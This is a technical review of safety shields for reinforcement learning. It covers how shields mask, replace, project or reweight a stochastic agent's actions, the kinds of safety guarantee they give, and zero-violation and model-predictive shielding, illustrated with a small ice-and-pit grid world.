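# Guarantees for safety shields in reinforcement learning under stochastic policies

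## Shields, random policies and the meanings of "safe"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, including harmful ones. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that only exploits what it has already learned is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

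One response to this is a safety shield, a module that restricts or replaces the agent's actions so that a stated safety requirement holds. Engineers build or train the shield before the agent starts on the task. To do this, they need to know what must never happen and something about how the environment behaves, but not what the agent will learn to do. What a shield can guarantee depends on what "safe" means and on where the randomness comes from, as a very small example shows.

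### A grid with ice and a pit

A robot has to get from the start to the goal on this grid:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North row | dry | dry | dry |
| Centre row | start (dry) | ice | goal |
| South row | wall | pit | wall |

The robot can move north, east, south or west. A move into a wall or off the grid leaves it where it is, and on dry cells every other move goes as intended. On the ice, a move north, east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in the pit with probability 0.1, while a move south always ends in the pit. The robot loses one point for each move and gains ten for reaching the goal. An episode lasts from the start until the robot reaches the goal or the pit.

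The grid is a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a model with states, actions and, for each state and action, probabilities of the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so how the robot reached the ice does not affect them. A policy is the agent's rule for acting. A deterministic policy specifies one action in each situation, whereas a stochastic policy specifies a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent samples. The pit is a hazardous state, which means the robot must avoid it to meet the safety requirement, and reaching it is a violation.

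A robot that only maximises reward crosses the ice and falls in about one episode in ten. The straight route over the ice takes two moves and earns 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 points on average, while the dry detour through the north row earns 10 − 4 = 6. A penalty of more than ten points for falling would make the detour score higher, but an agent with no prior knowledge learns about the penalty only by falling.

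The minimal risk of a state s is the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from s. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define it as an infimum over all policies and write it as V_min(s). On the grid it is 0 in every dry cell, 0.1 on the ice and 1 in the pit. No rule forbids standing on the ice, but a robot there can't be certain of avoiding the pit, because every way off the ice carries at least a 10% chance of a fall. Prevention therefore has to happen one move earlier, before the robot steps onto the ice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with the example of a car heading for a cliff, where the car has to slow down long before anything abnormal, such as falling, can be detected.

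### Why the shield comes before the task

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed distribution over actions, and returns the distribution the agent will use. This definition covers shields that mask actions and those that replace them. The function does not depend on the policy, so the same shield can be used with an untrained agent and a fully trained one.

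Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield upfront, from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment's dynamics. They do this because an agent without prior knowledge can learn which states are undesirable only by visiting them, so avoiding those states throughout exploration requires knowledge from another source. Safety critics, which are trained functions that estimate the future risk of an action, also have this limitation. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) observe that these critics need exposure to unsafe transitions to make their estimates. Somebody has to supply that exposure beforehand, from a simulator, an old log or a map.

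Some methods do build the shield while the agent learns, but this has drawbacks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that changes continuously as new data is generated, which forces trade-offs between safety and exploration. *ProSh* (2025) also learns its shield. Its guarantees depend on the accuracy of its backup critic, and it leaves to future work a risk margin that would keep the agent safe early in training, when the agent most needs a shield.

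A shield built in advance can still be wrong. Könighofer and colleagues stress that its guarantees are always relative to the model of the world it was built from. If that model marks ice as dry ground, the shield will let the robot walk onto the ice.

### Three sources of chance

Suppose the robot always steps from the start onto the ice, where it goes east with probability 0.95 and south with probability 0.05. Its chance of falling is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145.

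That risk comes from two separate sources of randomness, the agent's sampling and the environment's transitions, and removing one does not remove the other. If the policy is deterministic, so that the robot always goes east, the risk drops to 0.1, because the ice is still slippery. If the ice is dry instead and the policy is unchanged, the risk is 0.05, because the robot still sometimes walks south.

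The data used to build the shield are a third source of chance. Suppose engineers watched twenty crossings of the ice and took the observed frequency of slips as the true probability. With probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%, they saw no slips, and their shield treats the ice as dry ground. Chance in the data can make a shield unsafe even when neither the agent nor the environment is random. Suppose the ice is dry, the robot follows a fixed route, and the engineers worked from a log of random walks in which, by luck, nobody stepped south from the middle cell. If they count untried moves as harmless, their shield does not block the step into the pit, and a robot whose route runs south through that cell falls in every time. The same gap in the data affects all later episodes, unlike slips, which are drawn afresh in each one.

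A shield affects each source of danger differently. The agent's sampled action passes through the shield, which can therefore remove that source entirely. The slip happens after the shield has acted, so the shield can only keep the robot away from places where a slip matters. The data are already fixed when the shield starts to operate. Physical systems combine all of these sources. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) guarantees safety only with high probability, citing disturbances to the state, uncertainty in the statistical model of the dynamics, and noise in the observations. Observation noise adds a further difficulty because a shield that is given the wrong cell for the robot applies the wrong rule. Könighofer and colleagues' basic account assumes that the shield has the exact state.

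### Four kinds of guarantee

Researchers mean different things by a "safe" policy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways of writing the safety constraint. Most of the confusion about shields comes from not distinguishing four kinds of guarantee.

A **zero-violation guarantee** means that the probability of ever reaching a hazardous state is exactly zero. On the grid, the robot may take the detour but may never step onto the ice. It may also bump into a wall forever, since the guarantee concerns only the pit. Such a guarantee is possible only if the minimal risk of the starting state is zero. If the north row were also ice and the robot could not stay at the start, no policy would meet the requirement, so no shield could enforce it. Könighofer and colleagues give the less artificial example of a drone that cannot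 rule out a collision with other aircraft that fly very erratically.

A **risk limit** caps the probability of reaching a hazardous state in an episode. With a limit of 0.1, the robot may cross the ice once in every episode. Over twenty episodes it then has an 88% chance of at least one fall, without ever breaching the limit. The limit applies only to the total risk in an episode, not to how that risk arises. A policy that takes the detour nine times in ten, and otherwise slides or jumps until it is in the pit, has the same risk as one that always makes a single careful crossing. If an episode never ends, an event with a small fixed probability at each step will eventually happen, so Könighofer and colleagues often count only violations within a fixed number of steps.

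A **limit on expected cost** requires the total cost of bad events in an episode to stay below a threshold on average. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this form to its having the same structure as the reward, which lets standard algorithms handle both. They show that if each step in a hazardous state costs one unit, the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of hazardous steps. An expected-cost limit of 0.1 therefore implies a risk limit of 0.1. A risk limit of 0.1 does not imply the same limit on expected cost. If a robot has a 0.1 chance of falling when it crosses the ice, and a fallen robot waits twenty steps for rescue, the expected cost of one crossing is 2. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the two limits as different problems, and note that a suitable choice of cost can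 make the expected-cost limit imply the risk limit.

Two details weaken the expected-cost form further. First, a threshold of 1 or more does not limit the probability of a violation, so the robot may fall in every episode if it is rescued quickly. Second, many formulations discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fall at step 50 counts for only 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, so a limit of 0.01 would accept a robot that falls in late in every episode.

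Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show that a policy can meet a limit on average damage while some episodes far exceed it. In their example, the agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If total damage must never exceed five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. If *expected* damage must not exceed five units, the best policy they give goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. This policy also averages five units of damage, but about one episode in six has none and about one in seven has more than ten.

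A guarantee with a **stated statistical confidence** has the form "the shield keeps the risk below 0.1, with 95% confidence". Here 0.1 bounds the probability of a fall in an episode, and 95% is how often the procedure would yield a sound shield if the engineers repeated it with fresh samples. In the remaining 5% of cases, the guarantee puts no bound on the risk, and running more episodes with the same shield does not correct the error. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain guarantees of this kind by giving each unknown probability an interval. For twenty crossings without a slip, their method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives a slip probability between 0 and about 0.17 at 95% confidence. Further crossings without a slip narrow the interval, but its upper end never reaches 0. Samples alone cannot prove that a transition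 is absent, as they note, so a zero-violation guarantee needs a further assumption, such as a known list of possible transitions or a known minimum probability for each.

The confidence level of a guarantee can also fall during training. Mestres and colleagues' method, which constrains the learning algorithm and uses no shield, keeps the violation of its safety constraint below a stated bound through K policy updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure probability allowed for each update. If δ is 0.0001, the guaranteed probability falls to 90% over 1,000 updates.

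### Why some probabilities have to be exactly zero

An action is dangerous in a state if it can lead to a state with positive minimal risk. If the agent reaches the first state with probability q and takes the action there with probability p, and the lowest risk any policy can achieve after the action is m, then the overall probability of a violation is at least q × p × m. When all three numbers are positive, the risk stays above zero however well the agent acts later in the episode. A robot that steps east from the start only once in a hundred episodes, and otherwise behaves perfectly, still has a risk of at least 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per episode. Over a thousand episodes, its chance of a fall is at least 63%.

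Castellano and colleagues prove the exact version for finite MDPs. They give the agent a budget of damage it may still incur, and show that a policy is feasible exactly when it assigns probability 0 to every action that needs more budget than remains. A zero-violation guarantee is the case where the budget starts at zero.

Ordinary learning algorithms produce policies that break this condition by design. A Gaussian policy, the usual choice for continuous actions such as steering angles, has positive density on every real number, so any range of dangerous values has a positive probability, although each single value has probability zero. If a robot aims to stay on a line with a standard deviation of 10 cm and the edge of a pit lies 40 cm away, about 3 steps in 100,000 go over the edge. For discrete actions, a common choice is the softmax, which makes an action's probability proportional to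 the exponential of its estimated value. The softmax can make an action very unlikely but never impossible. Lim and colleagues trace this to entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness that many algorithms include to aid exploration and that encourages the policy to give every action some probability.

The cliff example in Drake University's *RL q learning* shows how random actions affect an agent that has learned its task well. The agent walks a grid beside a cliff. It usually takes the action it rates best, but with probability 0.1 it takes a random one. Q-learning finds the optimal path, which runs along the edge, so the agent occasionally falls off when it moves at random. Sarsa takes the random moves into account and learns a longer path further from the cliff. This path is safer, but a run of random downward moves would still carry the agent over the edge.

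Making the agent deterministic would remove these falls, but it is enough for the policy's support, the set of actions with positive probability, to contain only safe actions. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) defines a safe stochastic policy as one that samples an action outside the safe set with probability zero, and notes that sampling from such a policy or evaluating it can be computationally demanding. In *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024) start with policies that give every action positive probability and truncate them by having the agent redraw until it gets a safe action. If the robot at the start would go north with probability 0.2, east with 0.7 and west with 0.1, truncation removes east and leaves north with 2/3 and west with 1/3, so the robot still explores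 but never steps on the ice.

Suttle and colleagues assume that the safe set is known in every state, and in their main setting the environment is deterministic. Imitating safe behaviour does not replace that knowledge. Lim and colleagues fit one of their policies only to safe transitions, but acknowledge that the fitted policy may still give positive probability to states outside the data.

An agent can therefore act at random and never cause a violation if every dangerous action has probability zero. The question is whether a shield built before the task can ensure this when the environment is also random, or when its list of dangerous actions comes from an estimated model or a trained network. If it can't, the remaining questions are which weaker guarantee holds, under what assumptions, and how much safe behaviour the shield must block to provide it.

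## How a shield intervenes and what the agent then learns

A shield can act at several points between the policy and the environment, and where it acts affects both what the agent does and what it learns. In the earlier ice grid example, the robot's action probabilities at the start are 0.7 for east, 0.2 for north and 0.1 for west, and a shield that allows no risk blocks east.

### Masking, replacing, projecting and reweighting

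In pre-shielding, the shield uses its model of the environment to work out which actions are permitted and gives the agent a list of them before the agent chooses. The agent sets the probability of every blocked action to zero and divides the others by their sum, here 0.3. This renormalisation gives 0, 2/3 and 1/3, as truncation did earlier, so north remains twice as likely as west. Könighofer and colleagues note that common algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning have masked versions that accept such a list. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies the list as a Boolean mask, a yes or no for each action at each step.

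In post-shielding, the agent samples an action and the shield replaces it if it is unsafe. This needs no access to the learning algorithm, so it works even on a finished policy, but the result depends on the replacement rule. The basic post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues always substitutes the same, arbitrarily chosen safe action. If that action is west, the robot's probabilities become 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and it spends most of its time bumping into the edge of the grid. They also propose that the agent rank actions and the shield take the first safe one. Suttle and colleagues' method redraws until it gets a permitted action, which gives the same distribution as the mask.

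With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral over the permitted set, and this integral often has no convenient formula. Redrawing avoids the integral but can be slow. If a thousandth of the policy's probability lies on permitted actions, the agent needs 1/0.001 = 1,000 draws on average. There is still a 37% chance that 1,000 draws all fail, and it takes about 4,600 draws to bring that chance down to 1%.

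A robot with a control deadline can't wait that long. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) draws 100 or 200 candidates, depending on the task, and picks the one closest to the proposed action among those its safety critic accepts. If the critic accepts none, the filter executes the mean action of a policy trained for safety. If each draw had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being permitted, 200 draws would include a permitted action only 18% of the time, though candidates from the safety-trained policy should do better. The filter can execute the mean action without the critic's approval, so when the critic rejects every candidate, safety depends entirely on the safety-trained policy.

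Instead of redrawing from the policy, a shield that uses projection solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the permitted set is convex, there is exactly one closest action. Projection moves all the blocked probability onto the boundary of the permitted set, so the resulting distribution differs from the one redrawing produces. For example, if a robot draws its speed from a normal distribution centred on 1 m/s and the limit is also 1 m/s, projection makes it drive at exactly the limit half the time, which leaves no margin for an error in the shield's model.

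A shield can also reweight the whole distribution without ruling on single actions. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, multiply each action's probability by the estimated probability that it is safe, then renormalise:

π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) × P(safe|s,a) / P_π(safe|s)

Here π is the original policy, π⁺ is the shielded one, and the denominator is the average safety of π in state s. If P(safe|s,a) is 0 for east and 1 for the others, the result is again 0, 2/3 and 1/3. If P(safe|s,a) for east is 0.9 instead, the probabilities become about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.11, and the shield's estimate of the chance of a safe step rises only from 0.93 to 0.932. Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original on that estimate. However, an action keeps some probability unless its estimated safety is exactly zero.

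### Which action gets the credit

Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that turned out well. They follow the average of Ψ ∇log π(a|s), where Ψ measures how good the outcome was and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. If the agent sampled east and the shield executed north, the a in this formula could be either action.

One option is to credit the sampled action and treat the shield as part of the environment, so choosing "east" at the start moves the agent north. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains that this gives an unbiased gradient for projected actions, but the agent does not learn to avoid choosing east. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead recommends training the critic, the network that estimates the value of actions, on the executed action, because it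 would otherwise attribute outcomes to actions the agent never took.

Crediting the executed action distorts a policy gradient if the action's probability still comes from the unshielded policy. Suppose north and west both return 6 points, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Under the mask, the average gradient for a softmax policy's preferences for east, north and west is 6 × (π⁺ − π), or −4.2, +2.8 and +1.4. North gains on west only because it was already more likely. With returns of −6, the signs flip and the update favours east, the blocked action.

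Projection also causes a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. With a limit of 1 m/s, proposals of 1.1 and 5 m/s lead to the same movement and the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward to prefer the milder one. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments with A2C, an algorithm with a stochastic policy, this penalty clearly improved returns when balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor, but slightly lowered them in a navigation task where the best route runs close to obstacles. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones found the optimal path.

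### Does a differentiable shield keep a guarantee that rejection loses?

Yang and colleagues argue that shields which reject actions can prevent an agent from ever learning the best policy, even with perfect safety information. The agent updates its own policy π using actions chosen by the shielded policy π⁺, which never tries some of the actions that π would take. Their method, probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), uses log π⁺ in the gradient and adds a penalty for unsafe policies. They state that PLPG converges to an optimal policy given perfect safety information, and that rejection-based shields cannot use this gradient because they are not differentiable.

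The push on north and west shows that the mismatch is real, but fixing it does not require a special kind of shield. With perfect information, the shield's outputs are fixed zeros and ones, and the renormalised probabilities are smooth functions of the policy's parameters, so any masked algorithm can differentiate them. For a permitted action, log π⁺ = log π − log Z, where Z is the total probability that π gives to permitted actions. The gradients computed with log π and log π⁺ therefore differ by the average of Ψ ∇log Z. This term is zero if Ψ is an exact advantage (the return minus the shielded agent's average return from that state), because the advantage averages to zero in each state. Algorithms have to estimate the advantage, so some bias can remain with log π, and using log π⁺ removes it.

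An agent would need to try the actions its shield blocks to find the best *unshielded* policy, but not to find the best shielded one, which never takes them. Alshiekh and colleagues observed that a shield and an MDP together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs also converges under a shield, provided the replacement rule does not change over time. Redrawing blocked actions from the agent's own policy breaks this condition unless the algorithm treats the redraws as a mask, because the policy changes as the agent learns. Convergence to an optimal policy is also not guaranteed for neural networks, since gradient methods can settle at a local optimum.

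For projection, Markgraf and colleagues prove that a class of stochastic-policy algorithms that includes A2C makes identical updates whether the shield is treated as part of the policy or of the environment. With deterministic policies, differentiating through the shield can harm training, because the derivative of a projection is zero in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Several of their runs with the deterministic algorithm TD3 failed to converge for this reason, while runs that treated the shield as part of the environment did not have this problem. Adding penalty terms fixed the failures, but the differentiable version took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

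PLPG reduced violations in Yang and colleagues' experiments, which covered three games with five training runs per setting. With perfect sensors, it had 25.7% fewer violations than a rejection-based shield and 50.2% fewer than PPO without a shield. Part of that reduction came from the added penalty, since combining it with the shielded gradient gave 10.8% fewer violations than the shielded gradient alone. Violations continued even with perfect sensors because a shield that looks only one step ahead misses slower dangers. In the car-racing game, the sensors did not capture the car's momentum, and the rejection-based shield led to 18% more violations than no shield. The stronger argument for PLPG is that, with noisy sensors, it can use a probability such as 0.6, which a rejection-based shield has to round to yes or no.

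### Shielding from the start or only at the end

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the agent should train with the shield. Hybrid systems, such as a bouncing ball, combine continuous motion with sudden changes. The "pre-shielded" agents chose from permitted actions throughout training, while the "post-shielded" agents trained freely and had unsafe actions corrected only at deployment. The two groups therefore differed in both the timing and the type of intervention.

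The five case studies included cruise control, a voltage converter and an oil pump. In training, the unshielded and post-shielded agents received a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each violation, but their evaluation scores excluded these penalties. Larger penalties made the unshielded agents safer but did not guarantee safety. In an earlier example, an agent lost 1 point for each hit that kept a ball bouncing and 1,000 for letting it come to rest, and it still learned an unsafe strategy. The shielded agents had no violations in evaluation. Because the shields came from sampled simulations, this is statistical evidence of safety, not proof.

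Agents trained with the shield generally did better than those given it only at deployment. In cruise control, where a car has to follow another closely without hitting it, the average cost was 6,912 with the shield in training and 11,371 without, after training with a penalty of 10. When added only at deployment, the shield intervened 13.5 times on average, overriding a strategy the agent had learned without it. Optimising the shield's replacement actions for cost reduced the average cost only to 10,768 and raised the number of interventions to 17.4.

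Shielding can also speed up learning, because the agent gathers experience in states it will actually visit. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone, and the shielded agent converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded one took. They caution that a restrictive shield can instead slow learning, since the agent may learn something about the task from unsafe states.

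### Taking the shield away

Engineers may want to drop the shield after training to save computation. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) report that a joint safety filter for 20 robots takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while the policy alone takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot.

In the ice grid, removing the mask after training can make the robot unsafe. Suppose the robot keeps one preference number per action and turns these into probabilities with a softmax. Under a mask, the preference for east has no effect on the robot's behaviour, so training never changes it. The robot learns to go north 99% of the time by raising its preference for north and lowering that for west by the same amount. If the engineers then remove the mask, the robot steps onto the ice about one time in three. In a neural network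 the preference for east may drift, because states and actions share parameters, but no reward signal lowers it. Neither of Alshiekh and colleagues' ways of crediting a replaced action solves this problem. Even punishing the unsafe proposal does not guarantee that it disappears from the final policy, so they keep the shield on.

Gadipudi and colleagues trained simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with a stochastic policy, behind a filter that corrected unsafe moves. When the trained robots ran without the filter, they collided in 98% of episodes. During training, the filter had hidden the consequences of the unsafe moves the policy proposed, so the critic overvalued them. It had also kept near-collisions out of the training data.

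Adding a safety reward helps, but not reliably. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a training-time filter with a reward for proposing actions that need no correction. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter at deployment. But when Gadipudi and colleagues tested the method with up to three robots, policies with only local sensing collided in up to 44% of episodes. Their own method learns only from executed actions and also trains the policy to copy the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision states. It had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with local sensing (a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.17% on the average collision rate), but collided in up to 8.3% of episodes when the robots could observe the whole scene.

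Both methods also stop sampling at deployment and execute the policy's mean action, so these results do not show how safe a policy would be if it kept sampling its actions. Gadipudi and colleagues prove a bound on the collision probability at each step for robots with simple dynamics, but the bound holds only if the artificial training states cover the states the robots later visit.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests lifting the shield gradually as the agent's own policy becomes safe. This would require evidence that the policy is safe without the shield, and good behaviour under the shield is poor evidence of that. Other work keeps the shield, or safety filter, permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots use the same filter in training and deployment and learn strategies that avoid needless corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement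 Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with the same filter in both phases, the agent eventually performs as well as one trained to respect the safety constraints.

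## Shields that allow no risk at all

The strictest kind of shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid every violation, however the environment behaves. Alshiekh and colleagues find these actions by solving a game between the agent and the environment.

### A requirement, an abstraction and a game

Engineers write the requirement in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", so the requirement for the ice grid is G(not in the pit). The method accepts only requirements that, if broken, are broken at a definite step and can't be repaired afterwards, such as "never enter the pit". This excludes "eventually reach the goal", because a robot that hasn't reached the goal after a thousand steps may still get there.

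A requirement can also depend on the past. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A standard procedure translates the formula for this requirement into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads events one by one and enters an error state as soon as they break the requirement. Its states record how long ago the valve moved. The error state corresponds to the pit in the grid.

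The model of the environment is a safety abstraction, a smaller model that keeps only what matters for safety. For the tank, it specifies only that up to 1 litre flows out each second and that between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. It contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn about. The abstraction has to include every sequence of events that the real environment can produce, and it may include others.

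In the game, the environment picks any event the abstraction allows, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state. The winning region is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game in this region. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The resulting shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres. When the level is low, the shield holds the valve open until the tank contains 4 litres, since up to 3 litres can drain before a closed valve may open again.

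Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the requirement and interferes as little as possible, but both results are relative to the abstraction. Every blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction, but the real environment may be milder. For example, if the real inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres is safe, yet the shield blocks it.

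If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the agent wins the game and the shield permits every action from then on. The proof still holds because it covers only environments that fit the abstraction, but a deployed shield needs a different response, such as an emergency stop.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

For a finite MDP, a short algorithm finds the winning region:

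1. Let W be the set of all non-hazardous states.
2. Delete from W every state in which each action has a positive probability of leaving W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing.

The shield then permits an action in a state of W only if every possible next state is also in W.

On the ice grid, W starts as the four dry cells, the ice and the goal, where the episode ends. In the first pass, the algorithm deletes the ice, because every move from it can end in the pit. In the second pass, it checks the dry cells against the smaller set. The robot can go north from the start, and east or west from the middle of the north row, so both cells stay. The two corners also stay, because no move from them leads onto the ice. The algorithm then stops, since it has no more cells to delete. The shield blocks two of the sixteen actions available in the four dry cells: east from the start and south from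 the middle of the north row.

Deletions can spread further than this. Könighofer and colleagues describe a drone that flies north or east towards a building while a south-west wind may push it diagonally. One column from the building, either move can end in a crash. Two columns away, the wind can push the drone into the first column whichever move it makes, and three columns away it can do so in two steps. All these cells are dangerous, although the nearest crash may be three moves off. They compute the same result by growing the set of dangerous states backwards from the hazardous ones, which takes time proportional to the size of the model's graph.

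### Why random choices cause no violations

If the episode starts in W and the agent samples only permitted actions, the probability of a violation is zero. This holds for any distribution over those actions, including one that changes from step to step or depends on everything that has happened so far.

The proof is by induction. The first state is in W by assumption. If the present state s is in W, it has at least one permitted action, since the algorithm would otherwise have deleted it. Each permitted action leads to W with probability 1. Writing π(a|h) for the probability that the agent takes action a after history h,

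P(next state in W | h) = Σ π(a|h) × P(next state in W | s, a) = Σ π(a|h) × 1 = 1,

where the sum runs over the permitted actions. The agent's probabilities add up to 1 whatever they are, so they drop out of the result. The chance of having left W is therefore zero at step 1, at step 2 and at every later step, and adding up these zeros, even infinitely many of them, still gives zero. Because W contains no hazardous state, the guarantee holds for episodes of any length.

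The algorithm also deletes no more than necessary. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability in the MDP. In a state deleted in the first pass, every action has at least probability p of causing a violation on the next step. From a state deleted in pass k, the probability of a violation within k steps is at least pᵏ, whatever the agent does. So W contains exactly the states whose minimal risk is zero, and the shield blocks an action in one of these states only if no zero-violation policy could take it there. This agrees with Castellano and colleagues' condition for a damage budget of zero.

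W depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability. If the robot slipped on the ice once in a billion moves instead of once in ten, the algorithm would delete the same cell. A zero-violation guarantee therefore requires a complete list of the transitions that can happen, but not accurate probabilities. Including a transition that can't happen may make the shield block more than it needs to, but doesn't make it unsafe.

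The proof also requires the shield to act on every step. Suppose a software fault disables it on 1% of steps, and the unshielded robot goes east from the start with probability 0.7. The chance of a fall on each step from the start is then at least 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0007. Over 1,000 such steps, the chance of a fall is about 50%.

When these conditions hold, agents that explore at random can train without a single violation. In another of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a neural network learned to steer a car around a block by choosing directions at random, favoring those it rated higher. The shield needed only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

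### When zero is out of reach

A zero-violation guarantee is impossible if the algorithm deletes the starting state, and unbounded noise often makes it delete every state. For example, a robot might drive along the middle of a path 2 metres wide, where each step adds a normally distributed sideways error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The chance of going over the edge from the middle is only about 10⁻²³ per step, but every action in every position has some chance of doing so, so the first pass deletes every state. There are exceptions, such as noise that affects only a quantity irrelevant to safety.

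Engineers can avoid the problem by assuming that large errors never occur. If they cut off the noise at five standard deviations, the robot may drive anywhere more than 50 cm from the edge, and the algorithm again finds a useful set of states. The shield then prevents all violations in the truncated model, but without truncation the noise exceeds the cut-off about once in 1.7 million steps, and the guarantee does not cover those cases.

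Even where noise is bounded, rare events can leave the agent with almost no allowed actions. Suppose that on dry ground, one move in a million ends in a randomly chosen neighbouring cell. The algorithm deletes the ice in its first pass. In the second it deletes the middle of the north row and the start, which both border the ice, and in the third it deletes the two corners, leaving only the goal. Yet a robot that takes the detour would fall into the pit in fewer than one episode in ten million.

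Könighofer and colleagues similarly argue that a model in which sensors and actuators never fail is too optimistic, while a worst-case model in which they may fail at any moment is too pessimistic to yield useful results. In practice, then, a zero-violation guarantee usually depends on which improbable events the modeler leaves out.

### Checking one recovery at a time

The deletion algorithm also needs a finite list of states. Physical systems have continuous positions and speeds, and dividing these into cells quickly produces too many. Using ten intervals for each of eleven state variables gives 100 billion cells.

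*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) avoids the list by checking only the state the agent is about to enter. The method, MPS, needs a backup policy and an invariant set. The shield switches to the backup policy to keep the system safe or bring it to safety. The invariant set is a set of safe states that the system, once inside, never leaves while it follows the backup policy. For a car, the backup policy could be to brake, and the invariant set could be the states in which the car is stopped away from obstacles.

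At each step, the shield simulates the proposed action and then the backup policy from the resulting state. If the backup policy reaches the invariant set within N steps without passing through a hazardous state, that state is recoverable and the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it executes the backup policy's action.

Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s, 12 metres from a wall, and its brakes decelerate it at 5 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at its current speed. If it coasts for 0.1 seconds, it is 11 metres from the wall and still needs 10 to stop, so the shield permits coasting. If it instead accelerates at 5 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, it reaches 10.5 m/s at 10.975 metres from the wall and needs 11.025 metres to stop, so the shield rejects this action and brakes. Once the car has slowed a little, the agent can take over again.

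The safety proof follows the same steps as the one for the grid, with the recoverable states in place of W. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield accepts the agent's action, the next state is recoverable because the shield has just checked it. If the shield rejects the action, the backup policy takes the first step of a recovery already known to work, and the next state is recoverable because the rest of that recovery starts there. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops a variant of the method and bases its guarantee on the same argument.

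Bastani treats the agent's policy as deterministic, but the proof also holds for a stochastic policy as long as the shield checks the action that the agent has sampled. The proof would fail if the software sampled one action to check and another to execute.

Avoiding the list makes the shield less permissive. Every recoverable state has a minimal risk of zero, but some states with a minimal risk of zero are not recoverable. For example, a shield whose backup policy can only brake will keep a car out of situations in which swerving would have been safe. Bastani used the cart-pole, a simulated cart that must move right while balancing a pole, to test how much the backup policy matters. With the invariant set alone and no policy for returning to it, the cart stayed safe but hardly moved. With a trained recovery policy, it got much further, though not as far as the unshielded agent.

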